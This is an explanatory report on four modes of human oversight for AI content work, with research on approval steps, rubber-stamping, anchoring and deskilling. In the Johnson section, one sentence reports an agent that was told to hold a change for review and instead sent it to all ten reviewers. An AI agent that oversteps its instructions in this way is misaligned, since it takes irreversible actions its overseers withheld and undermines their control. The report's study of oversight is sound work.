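# Four modes of human oversight for AI content work: agent-assisted, human-in-the-loop, human-on-the-loop and human-out-of-the-loop

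## The four modes and the terms they rest on

Human oversight of AI content work is the part of the work that people keep when an AI system writes, edits, translates or publishes material (text, images, audio or video) for an audience. Organisations divide the work in four main ways. In agent-assisted work, a person writes and the AI helps. With a human in the loop, the AI writes and a person must approve the result before it is published. With a human on the loop, the AI writes and publishes while a person watches and can step in. With a human out of the loop, the AI writes and publishes, and nobody is assigned to watch individual pieces.

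People use these names loosely. *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (Axios, 2025) lists three things that the best known, human-in-the-loop, can mean: AI assists people, AI hands over to a person at key moments such as payment, or people review the AI's finished work. A company that promises "humans in the loop" may mean any of these. The ambiguity matters more now that many AI systems are agents, which carry out several steps towards a goal and use tools along the way. A simple chatbot can only return text to whoever asked for it, but an agent with a login to the publishing system can publish the text to customers by itself, so it matters much more whether a person has to approve it first.

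### One product page, four arrangements

An online shop for outdoor clothing might use AI to rewrite 1,000 product pages a day. Each page is an item, a unit of content that the shop can publish, change or withdraw separately. The page for a child's raincoat, for example, starts as a brief, which consists of the supplier's data sheet and the shop's instructions on tone and length. The AI writes a draft from the brief. The draft may be checked against the data sheet before publication, when customers can see the page. A correction may follow later, because the page calls the coat waterproof when it is only showerproof.

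In the agent-assisted mode, a copywriter at the shop makes the page and decides what it says, while the AI makes suggestions, drafts parts or checks the work. It might suggest a title or flag that "waterproof" does not match the data sheet. The copywriter can use or ignore this input.

In the human-in-the-loop mode, the AI makes the whole page, but the page goes live only if a person approves it. The draft waits in a queue until an editor accepts, amends or rejects it. If no editor reviews the draft, the raincoat's old page stays live.

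In the human-on-the-loop mode, the AI makes the page and publishes it by default. An editor is assigned to watch the new pages and can stop, change or withdraw any of them, but if the editor is out sick, the page is still published.

In the human-out-of-the-loop mode, the AI makes and publishes the page, and no person has the job of watching it. People still wrote the instructions beforehand, may have banned certain claims, and may check complaint figures for the whole catalogue once a month. But the false claim "waterproof" stays on this page until an automatic check catches it or a customer complains.

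When a person must write or approve a page, correction fixes the errors they missed, but if the AI publishes by default, a person may first see the page when correcting it.

### A test for sorting any arrangement

Three questions, asked in order, sort an arrangement into one of the modes.

| Mode | Who makes the item? | Does it go live if nobody acts? | Does someone have the job of watching it, with power to stop or change it? |
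|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-assisted | A person, with AI help | No | Does not affect the mode |
| Human-in-the-loop | The AI | No | Does not affect the mode |
| Human-on-the-loop | The AI | Yes | Yes |
| Human-out-of-the-loop | The AI | Yes | No |

Making an item means deciding what it says, whoever typed the words. "If nobody acts" refers to the time after the draft exists, so a page that goes live at noon unless an editor objects counts as going live if nobody acts. The last question is about a person's job. Almost anyone at the shop could notice a bad page and complain about it, but a warehouse worker who happens to spot the raincoat error is not on the loop, because watching for errors isn't part of that worker's job.

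The test is useful for descriptions that sound clear but are not. Bachman (2025), in *Understanding Agency and Levels of Agent Autonomy*, a post for the software company Boomi, explains four levels of autonomy using the example of an overflowing email inbox. At the "humans on the loop" level, the AI writes and sends replies automatically, holding back only those the owner has said need approval. The test splits this level in two. The owner is in the loop for the held replies because they need approval. The rest go out by default, so whether the owner is on or out of the loop depends on whether anyone is watching them go. Bachman's general definitions are less consistent than the example. Bachman describes humans in the loop as the "ultimate decision-makers", but says in the next sentence that the AI has "the final say".

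### Gate and veto

The second question in the test matters most, and Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, give the fullest account of why. They distinguish the modes by what the person's action causes, rather than by picturing someone in or on a loop. A human in the loop is constitutive because the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A human on the loop is corrective. Every default run, meaning one in which nobody outside the process intervenes, yields an output, but the person can prevent, modify or override it.

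Baum and Laux call the constitutive contribution a gate and the corrective one a switch. A plainer word for the switch is "veto", the power to stop or change work that otherwise goes ahead. The two can look nearly identical on a screen. An older numbered scale of automation places "the computer acts if the human approves" and "the computer acts unless the human vetoes in time" on neighbouring steps, and Baum and Laux object that this hides a difference in kind. When the editor is overworked, absent or asleep, a gate fails closed and pages pile up unpublished, whereas a veto fails open and the pages go out.

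A mandatory sign-off is still a gate when it has become routine, because the page cannot appear without it. An editor who watches a page, finds nothing wrong and does nothing has made no causal difference to it, but Baum and Laux do not regard the watching as idle, because the editor would have intervened if the page had been defective. An editor who rewrites one live page becomes necessary to that version of the page, but this does not make the whole arrangement human-in-the-loop, because the mode describes what happens by default across all items.

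The answer also depends on where one draws the boundary of the process. Baum and Laux use the example of a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change but reroutes around traffic by itself, so the same driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for routes. The shop could easily end up in a similar position if safety warnings need an editor's approval and descriptive text does not. It would then have a human in the loop only for the warnings. It makes more sense to assign a mode to each kind of item, or each part of an item that can change separately, than to the whole company.

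The causal distinction alone does not separate all four modes. A copywriter and an approving editor are both constitutive, because their pages would not be public without them, so agent-assisted work differs from human-in-the-loop work in who made the item. Baum and Laux also use "on the loop" more broadly than the test above. They include people who review logs periodically and people who set constraints in advance, provided they can revise those constraints as the system runs. Under the test, an arrangement with only those people counts as human-out-of-the-loop. The test's narrower definition suits content better, because a monthly audit does not help the customer who is reading about the raincoat today, and Baum and Laux accept that neither kind of influence affects the individual decision.

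Publishing raises a difficulty that their scheme does not quite settle. For them, real-time correction means intervening before the output takes effect, but a web page takes effect every time somebody reads it. If an editor withdraws the raincoat page after an hour, customers who read it that morning have already been affected, though later customers will not be. A veto over published content is therefore often partly late, and in practice how late it is can decide whether the arrangement is acceptable.

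### What makes oversight effective

The mode describes a person's role in the process, but it is little guide to whether their oversight is effective. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) propose four conditions for effective oversight. They take its purpose to be mainly reducing risk, and they base the conditions on what a person would need to do that.

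One requirement is causal power, which means the person must be able to make a relevant difference. Sterz and colleagues exclude "pseudo-options" such as a stop button that does not work. The shop's equivalent might be a "withdraw" button that removes the page from the shop's own site but leaves the same text up on a marketplace that copied it. The person also needs what the paper calls epistemic access, which means understanding the situation well enough to recognise the risk and know what would avert it. They don't need perfect knowledge, but even a careful editor cannot tell from the finished page that "waterproof" is wrong without seeing the data sheet.

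Self-control, in this account, is the ability to decide on a course of action and follow through with it, and it includes control of one's attention. Sterz and colleagues give the example of someone overseeing a fleet of self-driving vehicles. The job is so uneventful that a normal person's mind wanders, which makes the oversight ineffective even though the person has done nothing outrageous. Reviewing a thousand product pages a day could well have the same effect. Finally, the person needs fitting intentions, meaning they must want to catch errors. Conflicting duties probably undermine this more often than malice does. For example, an editor whose bonus depends on how many pages they clear has a reason not to check each one carefully.

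These conditions come in degrees. Sterz and colleagues call a person effective when they are effective enough for the context, but they don't specify how much is enough. That leaves editors without a pass mark, although a single one would be hard to defend for content about both raincoats and medicines. They define moral responsibility as the combination of causal power, understanding and self-control, so an editor who never had the data sheet is not morally responsible for missing the error. They caution that legal responsibility may work differently.

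The mode of oversight does not determine how effective it is. Baum and Laux describe rubber-stamping, in which a person must click "approve" on every decision and does so without judgement. They argue that a well-prepared person with a veto may protect people better than such an approver. They reserve the term "human oversight" for the corrective role, reasoning that someone the process needs in order to run is part of it and so is badly placed to supervise it. The concern that a supervisor needs distance from the process is fair, but the restriction seems too strict for publishing. An editor at an approval gate who has the data sheet, the time and the will to reject a page meets all four conditions, and Baum and Laux allow that one person can hold both roles.

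### Where the vocabulary comes from

The "loop" was originally a literal control loop. McRuer and Krendel (1962) studied closed-loop control systems in *The Man-Machine System Concept*, in which a machine and an active human operator formed a single circuit. When a pilot flies by hand, for example, the instruments show a deviation, the pilot moves the controls, the aircraft responds and the instruments show the result. NASA titled one volume of a series on controlling space vehicles "Man in the Loop".

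As automation took over control, the phrase "in the loop" gained a second meaning. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) traces the change and distinguishes a control loop, in which instructions go back to the machine, from an information loop, in which a person is only kept informed. When Endsley and Kiris (1995) described the poor performance of operators who were "out of the loop", they chiefly meant people who had lost track of what the system was doing. The everyday expression "keep me in the loop" is also a request for information, with no expectation that the person will act on it. An editor who receives an automatic email about every new product page is in the loop in that sense, but has no power to approve or veto the page.

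Wilson and colleagues would drop the loop metaphor for most AI decision systems, because the output does not normally return to the source of the information. They call the reassuring use of the phrase "humanwashing", after greenwashing, and recommend asking what effect the human actually has. Their complaint is persuasive when the phrase is used on its own, but less so when terms are tied to a definite test. The labels are also now too common to avoid.

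The terms "in", "on" and "out of" the loop were in use in the debate over autonomous weapons by 2012. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), which argued for a ban on fully autonomous weapons, distinguished robots that use force only on a human command (in), robots that a human operator can override (on), and robots that act with no human input (out). It described this as a common way of dividing such weapons, and quoted a US Air Force prediction that humans would increasingly move from "in" to "on" the loop. The debate also exposed early the weakness of on-the-loop oversight. In some defences against incoming rockets, the operator had only a veto and about half a second to use it. A follow-up paper by Human Rights Watch (2013) applied the term "fully autonomous" to weapons that technically have a human on the loop, but with supervision so limited that the human is effectively out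 of it. In the terms of Sterz and colleagues, that operator holds an oversight position but meets hardly any of the conditions for effective oversight.

Civilian policy adopted the terms a few years later and changed them somewhat. *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence publishes Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (Ó Fathaigh, 2019) reports that an independent group set up by the European Commission published its guidelines on 8 April 2019. The guidelines, as reproduced in *Human Agency and Oversight*, define human-in-the-loop as the "capability for human intervention in every decision cycle". Read literally, this requires only that a human be able to intervene, so the power to veto any item would satisfy it. Human-on-the-loop means that humans can intervene during design and monitor the system in operation. The group also added the term human-in-command, which In Principle's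 *Human oversight of AI systems* summarises as high-level supervision that includes deciding when to use the system. Later official usage can be stricter. The Spanish government's data portal, datos.gob.es (2026), describes a human in the loop as someone who validates or corrects the AI's suggestion before anything happens.

Singapore's definitions are closer to the sorting test. The *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (second edition, 2020), from the country's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC), requires an affirmative human action before an in-the-loop decision can take effect. It uses "over the loop" and "on the loop" interchangeably for a supervisory role in which a person can take over. Out of the loop means that no human can override the decision. That definition is too narrow for publishing, where somebody can nearly always take a page down and what matters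 is whether anyone is responsible for noticing that they should. PDPC gives the example of an online store that recommends food products automatically, which it places out of the loop because a poor recommendation does little harm.

Other writers use the same labels for different arrangements. *Principles into Practice*, a guide to military AI ethics, distinguishes over-the-loop from on-the-loop and gives the person over the loop less ability to intervene. Wulf, Meierhofer and Hannich (2025), in *Architecting Human-AI Cocreation for Technical Services*, identify six modes in customer-support software. Their "human-in-the-loop" system works by itself and calls for a person only when it is unsure. They call mandatory approval "human-in-command", a phrase the European group uses for something different. If a business bought a "human-in-the-loop" product in their sense, pages would go live without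 approval whenever the AI's confidence was high. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace part of the confusion to the term's separate histories in aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning. In their account, today's user of an AI agent inherits the human's job from all three: preventing harm, authorising actions and supplying feedback that may train the next model.

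The list of four modes appears to have no single origin. The three loop terms were used together, and different writers seem to have added a more human-led mode before them as AI writing tools spread. Bachman's list is the closest match because it includes "AI assist". Wulf and colleagues have a "human-augmented" mode in a similar position. The marketing-software firm Search Atlas offers four approval tiers, from "draft-only" to "auto-deploy", but doesn't use the loop terms.

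"Agent-assisted" is the least settled of the four names. In customer service, an agent is traditionally a human employee, and Wulf and colleagues write of "human agents" who receive suggestions from an AI. "Agent-assisted" support can therefore mean that a person helps the customer, often after an automated system has failed to. In content work, the term means that an AI helps a person write.

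## Agent-assisted: a person writes and the AI helps

The AI's help can range from suggesting a synonym to writing a complete first draft. The work is agent-assisted as long as a person decides what the item says. Whether a person decided is easy to establish when the AI only corrects spelling, but harder when it writes most of the sentences.

### The writer who changes three words

Suppose the copywriter at the outdoor shop asks the AI for a page about the child's raincoat, reads the draft, changes three words and publishes it. It isn't obvious whether the copywriter or the AI wrote that page.

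Natarajan, Mathur and colleagues (2024), in *Human-in-the-loop or AI-in-the-loop?*, argue that many systems described as human-in-the-loop are really "AI-in-the-loop", because the human is in control and the AI supports them. Cheng and Cheng (2026), in *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows*, apply the contrast to AI agents. With AI in the loop, the person takes part continuously and makes the decisions, and the main danger is that they misread the AI's output or rely on it too much. With a human in the loop, the AI drives the process and the person steps in at selected points, so the main danger is the AI's own mistakes. *AI-Assisted Data Extraction for Systematic Reviews in Education* (2025) instead bases the distinction on whether the human or the AI does most of the work.

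In the case of the three words, what the copywriter had decided before the draft arrived is a more useful test than workload or control. The AI did nearly all the work, but a manager who dictates a letter is still its author without typing any of it. Having the final say doesn't make the copywriter the author either, since any editor who can reject a draft has that. If the copywriter had read the data sheet, decided that the coat was showerproof and suited to the walk to school, and said so in the instructions, then the draft carries out their decisions and they are the page's author. If they typed "write a page for this coat" and the result looked fine, the AI decided what to say and the copywriter approved it. This second case is human-in-the-loop, even if one of the three changes turned "waterproof" into "showerproof", because editors who approve drafts also make corrections.

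The classification has a practical consequence. A shop may let copywriters publish their own pages without a second reader, on the assumption that the writer has thought about every claim. If the writer has really only approved an AI's page, the shop is relying on a review that nobody knew they were supposed to carry out. (Whether anyone owns the copyright in such a page is a separate legal question.)

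*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) offers a more exact way to describe the writer's part. It borrows from computability theory, the study of what machines can compute, and treats the person as a source that the machine consults. A consultation counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different sets of possible results. In "trivial monitoring" there are no real queries, and the person can only let the process finish or stop it. In "endpoint action" there is one real query, at the end, and the person's answer is the output. In "involved interaction" there are several real queries, possibly an unlimited number, and the work passes back and forth between person and machine. The paper's example is a route planner, which might offer the driver one route to accept or reject, several routes to choose from, or a conversation about where to go,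 when to leave and how often to stop.

Conversation with the AI can give a person more control over the result than a choice at the end. Chiodo and colleagues point out that twenty yes-or-no questions can distinguish between 2²⁰ outcomes, or about a million, and nobody could choose from a list that long. A copywriter who answers the AI's questions about the coat's buyers, its weak points and the shop's tone can therefore shape the page far more than one who picks the best of five drafts.

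However, Chiodo and colleagues warn that many exchanges can hide superficial engagement, since small answers may hardly change the output. For example, a copywriter who replies "looks good, carry on" twenty times has contributed little to the page. They add that in genuine collaboration, the exchanges leave a record of what went into the result, but the more often the work passes back and forth, the harder it is to tell whose contribution caused an error.

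At least in experiments, people often barely change the AI's text, so many of them are approving it rather than writing. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence on AI and work, calls this "passive pasting". It describes a 2023 experiment by Noy and Zhang in which most participants with access to ChatGPT submitted its text unchanged or lightly edited, after three minutes of editing on average. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), writers with a chatbot had an average "AI overlap score" of 0.978. Another group, warned that detection software would scan their work, still averaged 0.953, and the two groups did not differ on any measure of behaviour or style.

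### Judgment formed with the AI or through it

The AI may shape a writer's decisions even when the writer makes all of them. Baum and Laux, whose distinction between gates and vetoes separates the loop modes, also distinguish arrangements by how the person's judgment relates to the AI's. In a complementary arrangement, the person and the AI form separate judgments, which are then combined. Their example is a judge who weighs a computer's risk score alongside the law and the facts of the case. In a hybrid arrangement, the person's judgment is formed partly from what the system shows them. A surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through an augmented-reality display could not reach the same judgment without it.

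Their test is whether the person could, in principle, have formed the same judgment independently. They accept that this is a matter of degree, and mention an analyst whose intuitions have been shaped by long exposure to a predictive model.

For writing, "in principle" makes the test too easy to pass. A copywriter who learned everything about the raincoat from the AI's draft could have read the data sheet instead, so their judgment would count as complementary. A publisher needs to know whether the copywriter actually did. Writers who rely on the AI to understand their subject may still produce good pages, but they have little basis for noticing when it is wrong. Baum and Laux make a similar point about supervisors, who need some ability to assess the system independently and can lose it by relying on the system's view.

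There is some evidence that writing with AI can shift writers' opinions. *Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) cites a 2023 experiment by Jakesch and colleagues in which people who wrote with an opinionated language model moved their stated views towards the model's.

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, tested how much it matters when a person contributes. In their study, 333 people and many copies of the AI model GPT-4 Turbo produced 427 versions of short stories in chains. One contributor planned a story, another wrote it, and others reviewed and revised it twice. Some chains were all human, some were all AI, and in the rest people took only one of the four roles. Separate readers rated creativity on a seven-point scale, and the researchers measured diversity by how much stories written from the same prompt differed in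 meaning.

| Who did the work | Diversity of the stories |
|---|---|
| People in every role | 0.53 |
| A person revised, AI did the rest | 0.40 |
| A person planned, AI did the rest | 0.36 |
| A person wrote the draft, AI did the rest | 0.28 |
| A person reviewed, AI did the rest | 0.21 |
| AI in every role | 0.19 |

People who planned a story but wrote none of its sentences influenced it more than people who wrote the whole draft from an AI's plan. This supports judging authorship by who decided what the item says. Reviewers had almost no influence, but they had less power than an editor who approves the work. They could only comment, and the AI mostly ignored their comments.

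The results also bear on anchoring, the tendency to stay close to whatever one sees first. Before any AI revision, drafts that people wrote from an AI's plan had a diversity of about 0.35, well below that of the all-human stories. Li and colleagues attribute this to anchoring. That may be right, but the writers also had instructions to base their stories on the plan, so some of the similarity comes from following instructions. People who revised finished AI drafts showed little anchoring. They cut and transformed large parts of the plot, which made the stories more varied but lower rated on average (4.54 for creativity, against 5.10 for the all-AI stories, a difference that was not statistically significant). So an AI draft doesn't always anchor the person revising it, but these people had instructions to revise and to add their own creativity, which is more encouragement than a copywriter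 with a heavy workload is likely to get.

### What the writer has to bring

A writer who wants to stay in charge should form a view of what the item ought to say before seeing the AI's version, but this alone is not enough to protect them from bad suggestions. In a randomised experiment by Tao and colleagues, 129 students on a data science course spent 20 minutes writing their own proposals for a data analysis before the AI model GPT-4.1 gave them eight suggestions for improvement. The researchers had arranged for four of the suggestions to be bad. For example, one brought in a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references, and another recommended irrelevant data.

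Students who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65% of the bad ones. Those who also had to write down a reason accepted 41% of the bad ones, and they were no less likely to accept good ones (86%, against 81% without the requirement). It is encouraging that such a simple measure helped so much, but 41% is still a lot, and many of the written reasons were shallow or revealed gaps in the students' knowledge of the subject. Having to give a reason also slows writers down without showing them whether a reference exists.

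Even writers who know their subject well can submit AI-assisted drafts that contain errors. Andrew, who runs a team of technical writers for Google's Chrome browser, describes this problem in *Generative AI has broken the subject matter expert/editor relationship*. Engineers used to send in drafts that were badly written but technically sound. Now the drafts look polished but contain errors, sometimes because the expert asked an AI tool to improve the prose and did not notice that it had also changed the code or the meaning. In other cases, Andrew suggests, people rely on AI for research because their employers have asked them to cover subjects they know less well. Editors have to check everything, so they take on some of the work that the expert avoided.

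Careful use of AI may not save the writer much time either. *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) reports experiments that rewarded people for original or well-written work. In the first, people with an AI assistant spent 18.6 minutes writing, and those without one spent 20.6. The paper attributes the small difference to the effort of reading, judging and revising the AI's text, which the rewards discouraged people from skipping. In Noy and Zhang's experiment, by contrast, editing took three minutes. A manager who introduces AI and doubles everyone's daily page quota will probably encourage people to paste in the AI's text with little revision.

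Editing AI drafts carefully can be worth the effort. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes a randomised trial in which people edited abstracts of scientific papers and reviewers decided which to accept. Whether an AI or a human had written the original made no significant difference. The amount of meaningful editing mattered most, and carefully edited AI abstracts did at least as well as human ones.

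### Whether the help improves the work

The broadest evidence, now somewhat old, comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. People with AI did much better than people alone (Hedges' g = 0.64, a difference of 0.64 standard deviations), but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23).

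The effect of combining people with AI depended on the type of task. When the task was to choose between fixed options, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.27). When it was to create something, such as a text or an image, the combination did better (g = 0.19). With only 34 results, that gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that creative work divides naturally, with the person supplying the insight and the AI filling in the routine parts. If so, this favours agent-assisted work over approval, because accepting or rejecting a finished draft is a choice between fixed options. This is an extrapolation, since they did not compare the two ways of producing content.

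They found that whether the person or the AI was better at the task had an even larger effect. When people outperformed the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). In one set of experiments they cite, people identified birds correctly 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. Their explanation is that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI.

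This is awkward for agent-assisted writing, because AI models have improved greatly since 2023. In *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026) had 28 writers with graduate training in creative writing and three AI models imitate 50 acclaimed authors. Expert judges preferred the human text in 82.7% of comparisons when the models worked from a prompt. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI text in 62% of comparisons. Judges without expertise preferred the AI text in both cases. If the pattern from the older experiments still holds, a growing number of writers will lower the measured quality of the prose by getting involved. But style is only part of what a writer contributes, because the text also has to be accurate.

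Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, studied a task closer to commercial content work. They randomly assigned 2,234 people to work with another person or with an AI agent on advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each pair had 40 minutes. The agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and could write and edit text, choose or generate images, and send messages, but only a person could submit an advertisement. People working with the agent produced 50% more advertisements each than people working with another person. Raters scored their text about 0.3 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images about 0.1 points lower. Their advertisements were also more alike.

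The researchers then paid to show 2,000 of the advertisements on the social network X, where they appeared about 4.9 million times. The two groups did not differ significantly in clicks, cost per click or the time people spent reading the report. The productivity gain is also hard to interpret. Nobody worked alone, so the experiment didn't measure how much the agent added to what one person would have done. In the human pairs, both people had to confirm each submission, which may have slowed them down.

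The experiment is close to the boundary between assistance and approval, because people with an AI partner made 73% fewer direct edits to the text and the agent did 58% of the text work. Ju and Aral found that people who delegated more got better but more uniform text, while those who kept their messages to the task got better advertisements without the uniformity. These are correlations, and the reason may be that better writers give better instructions. But they fit the evidence from the story chains that a person contributes variety mainly by making decisions. Uniformity may be welcome for a shop with thousands of pages, but it would be a problem for a magazine.

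### Whether writers lose their skills

Agent-assisted work depends on people who can write and judge writing, so AI help would undermine it if it weakened those skills. Some professional writers worry about this. In *Fabula* (2026), which describes a storytelling tool developed with writers, one participant said of some writing skills that "you only get better by doing it", and another was glad such tools hadn't existed in their childhood.

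The best-known study on the subject is weak evidence. Kosmyna and colleagues (2025) recorded the brain activity of 54 people as they wrote essays. According to the summary in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026), those using ChatGPT showed the weakest connectivity between brain regions and felt the least ownership of their essays. The summary also says they remained less engaged when they later wrote without it, but only 18 people took part in that last session. In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise its sample size, its analysis of the brain recordings and inconsistencies in its reporting of results.

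Larger experiments do find harm, though in other skills. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension. In one trial, people solved fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, which the researchers then removed without warning. On the last three problems, those who had used the AI solved 57% and the others 74%. This trial may have exaggerated the gap, because it screened out weak participants less effectively in the AI group. A second trial that corrected this flaw found a smaller gap, 71% for those who had used the AI and 77% for the others, and no significant difference in how often people gave up.

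How people used the AI seems to matter. In the second trial, those who said they had mainly asked for answers later solved 65% of the problems alone. Those who had asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had the AI. People chose how to use it, so this comparison does not prove that asking for answers caused the lower scores. Wu, Belem and Fu (2026) similarly found in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* that people who requested AI help with logic puzzles did worse once it was gone, and that those who put in more independent effort improved more.

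In the most relevant experiment, reported in *Learning not cheating* (Lira, Rogers and colleagues, 2025), people who practised writing cover letters with an AI tool improved more in their later writing than people who practised without it. People who were asked to predict the effect had expected the tool to harm learning. Just looking at a letter that the AI had revised worked equally well, which suggests that people learned from good examples. However, cover letters are short and conventional, and many people have seen few good ones. An experienced copywriter would probably learn less from an AI's example and lose more skill by no longer practising.

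These experiments lasted only minutes or days. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* calls for longer studies of how repeated AI use affects writers' skills and confidence. Until those studies exist, it seems sensible for writers to draft some items without AI help, particularly early in their careers.

### Johnson's case against autonomy

Some writers argue that their work will stay agent-assisted because nobody could specify it in advance. *Why long-running tasks autonomously carried out by agentic AI aren't the future* (Johnson, 2025) makes this argument about software documentation, which Johnson writes for a living. Johnson accepts that agents can do routine checks alone, such as fixing grammar and broken links, and reports that they corrected more than 70 small errors in an hour or two. But people rarely ask technical writers for these checks. Johnson estimates that 90% of the job is one-off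 requests in which each step depends on what the last one revealed, and compares it to a cook who tastes the soup, adds salt and tastes it again.

Johnson calls this keeping a human in the loop, but in this report's terms it is agent-assisted work, and a good example of involved interaction. The post includes a reconstructed conversation about adapting a page for a new API, the interface through which programs use a piece of software. The AI drafts the page and asks about two confusing tables. Halfway through, the engineers report that the new software doesn't distinguish between the tables, so Johnson has the AI merge them. Later Johnson suspects something is wrong, and the AI finds that it has described an element that doesn't exist.

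Some of the obstacles in the post were limits of 2025 agents. Most of the agents Johnson used finished within ten minutes or stopped with an error, and they usually couldn't open outside web pages. Johnson also feared that an early mistake would spread through all the later steps. By late 2026, agents can work on long tasks for hours, which would hardly be possible if every early mistake ruined the rest. One of Johnson's complaints still applies. An agent was told to prepare a change for review but not to send it yet, and it sent the change to all ten reviewers at once. A more capable agent is less likely to do this, but if it does, the reviewers still receive the unfinished work.

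The argument about feedback is stronger, though the conversation supports only part of it. Johnson speaks twelve times, mostly to ask for routine work, such as a style check, or to agree to something the AI has proposed. A current agent could do without those turns, and it could also have found the non-existent element by rereading the reference. Only the news from the engineers could not have been found in the AI's sources, and the choice between two sets of names was a matter of judgment. Even a more capable agent would need someone to tell it a fact that only an engineer knows, although it could ask the engineer directly.

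Johnson admits to being biased and doesn't want a future in which agents do most of the documentation. The 90% is one writer's estimate of one workload, and it probably overstates how much of the work needs a writer at every step. If an agent wrote the whole page and stopped only to ask about the tables and the names, Johnson would still have settled the hardest questions. The AI would have decided everything else, and Johnson would only be approving what the AI had written.

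## Human-in-the-loop: nothing is published without approval

When the AI decides what a page says, the editor who approves it may be the only person able to stop a mistake before customers read it. The editor's reliability depends on what they can see when they make the decision and how many other pages are waiting for approval.

### What happens at an approval step

An editor can approve a draft, edit and then approve it, reject it, or return it to the AI with a comment. To check whether the raincoat page is accurate, the editor at the outdoor shop needs the supplier's data sheet, preferably on the same screen.

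*Real-World Evaluation of an AI Agent Drafting Translational Impact Summaries* (2026) describes an unusually careful approval step. An AI agent compiled evidence of the impact of ten scholars' research, and the two staff members responsible for such reports reviewed its findings one by one. Their workbook showed each finding with its source and the agent's reasoning, and left out details that would have slowed them down without helping them judge. They could accept, edit or reject each finding, and add any the agent had missed. Designers of approval screens can easily forget that last option, but it matters because reviewers who only react to a draft have little reason to think about what isn't in it.

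The two reviewers worked without seeing each other's ratings, and a finding counted as usable only if both had accepted or edited it. Few publishers could have everything reviewed twice, but recording the reason for each rejection takes less work. The researchers used those reasons to sort the unusable findings by cause, and the shop could do the same to learn, for example, that the AI keeps misreading one supplier's data sheets. The record should also identify the editor and the exact version they approved, because if an agent tidies the wording afterwards, nobody has approved the new version.

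A refusal can be a sign that the approval step is working. In *(Human) Attention Is (Still) All You Need* (2026), an evaluation of AI-assisted social science, expert reviewers assessed 280 runs of AI research systems. When the person in charge refused to approve a flawed result, the researchers counted the failure as contained and did not penalize the system. That is fair, since approval is meant to stop bad work, but the measure overstates how well approval steps work, because someone who rejected everything would have a perfect record. The shop would also need to know how many good pages its editors hold back.

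### Approving a page, a batch or a plan

Editors can approve pages in batches. Mitchell and colleagues, who argue that working with agents wears down people's ability to oversee them, recommend letting an agent finish a logical unit of work and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. An editor who sees thirty jacket pages side by side may notice that the agent has changed "showerproof" to "waterproof" on every page that used the word, which is hard to spot when the pages arrive hours apart.

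Baum and Laux class batch review before release as a form of real-time correction with a delay, which would make it a veto. That seems right only if the batch is published unless somebody objects. If the batch can't be published until somebody signs it, the signature is, by their own definition, a gate for every page in it.

Batch approval is much weaker when the editor reads only a sample. If 20 pages in a batch of 1,000 are wrong and the editor opens 20 at random, there is about a two in three chance (0.98²⁰) that the editor sees no errors and publishes the batch with all 20 still in it. This is still human-in-the-loop, because nothing goes live until the editor acts, but the editor has approved 980 pages without reading them. Sampling works well for finding a fault that affects many pages, but it will usually miss a single bad page.

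An editor can also approve a plan before the AI writes anything. The plan for the raincoat page might be to call the coat showerproof, lead with its weight and recommend it for the walk to school. Changing a plan takes seconds, and in the story-chain experiment by Li and colleagues, people who planned had more influence on the result than people who wrote the draft. People also seem to take plans more seriously than other requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, reject 39% of the plans it submits for approval but only 3% of its requests for permission to take a single action.

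But approving the plan is not the same as approving the page. If the AI writes the page from an approved plan and publishes it without anyone acting on the draft, the editor is on the loop at most. The page may also depart from the plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do.

### The editor who can only press yes or no

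Suppose the shop removes the "edit" and "return" buttons, so that the editor can only accept or refuse the raincoat page. Baum and Laux would still place this editor in the loop, because the page cannot appear without the editor's approval. Chiodo and colleagues would call the arrangement trivial monitoring and compare it to having a human on the loop who can only stop the process. In their scheme, stopping doesn't count as a possible result, so the only possible result is the page as drafted, and the editor has no influence on what it says.

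The two accounts disagree because Chiodo and colleagues count the results that a person can bring about, while Baum and Laux ask what happens if the person does nothing. Counting results puts an editor who can only say yes or no in the same category as one who can only veto a page that otherwise goes live. What happens when the editor is away matters more to a publisher, so the yes-or-no editor counts as human-in-the-loop. Chiodo and colleagues are still right that this editor contributes nothing to the text, and they accept that being able to stop it is a crucial safety role.

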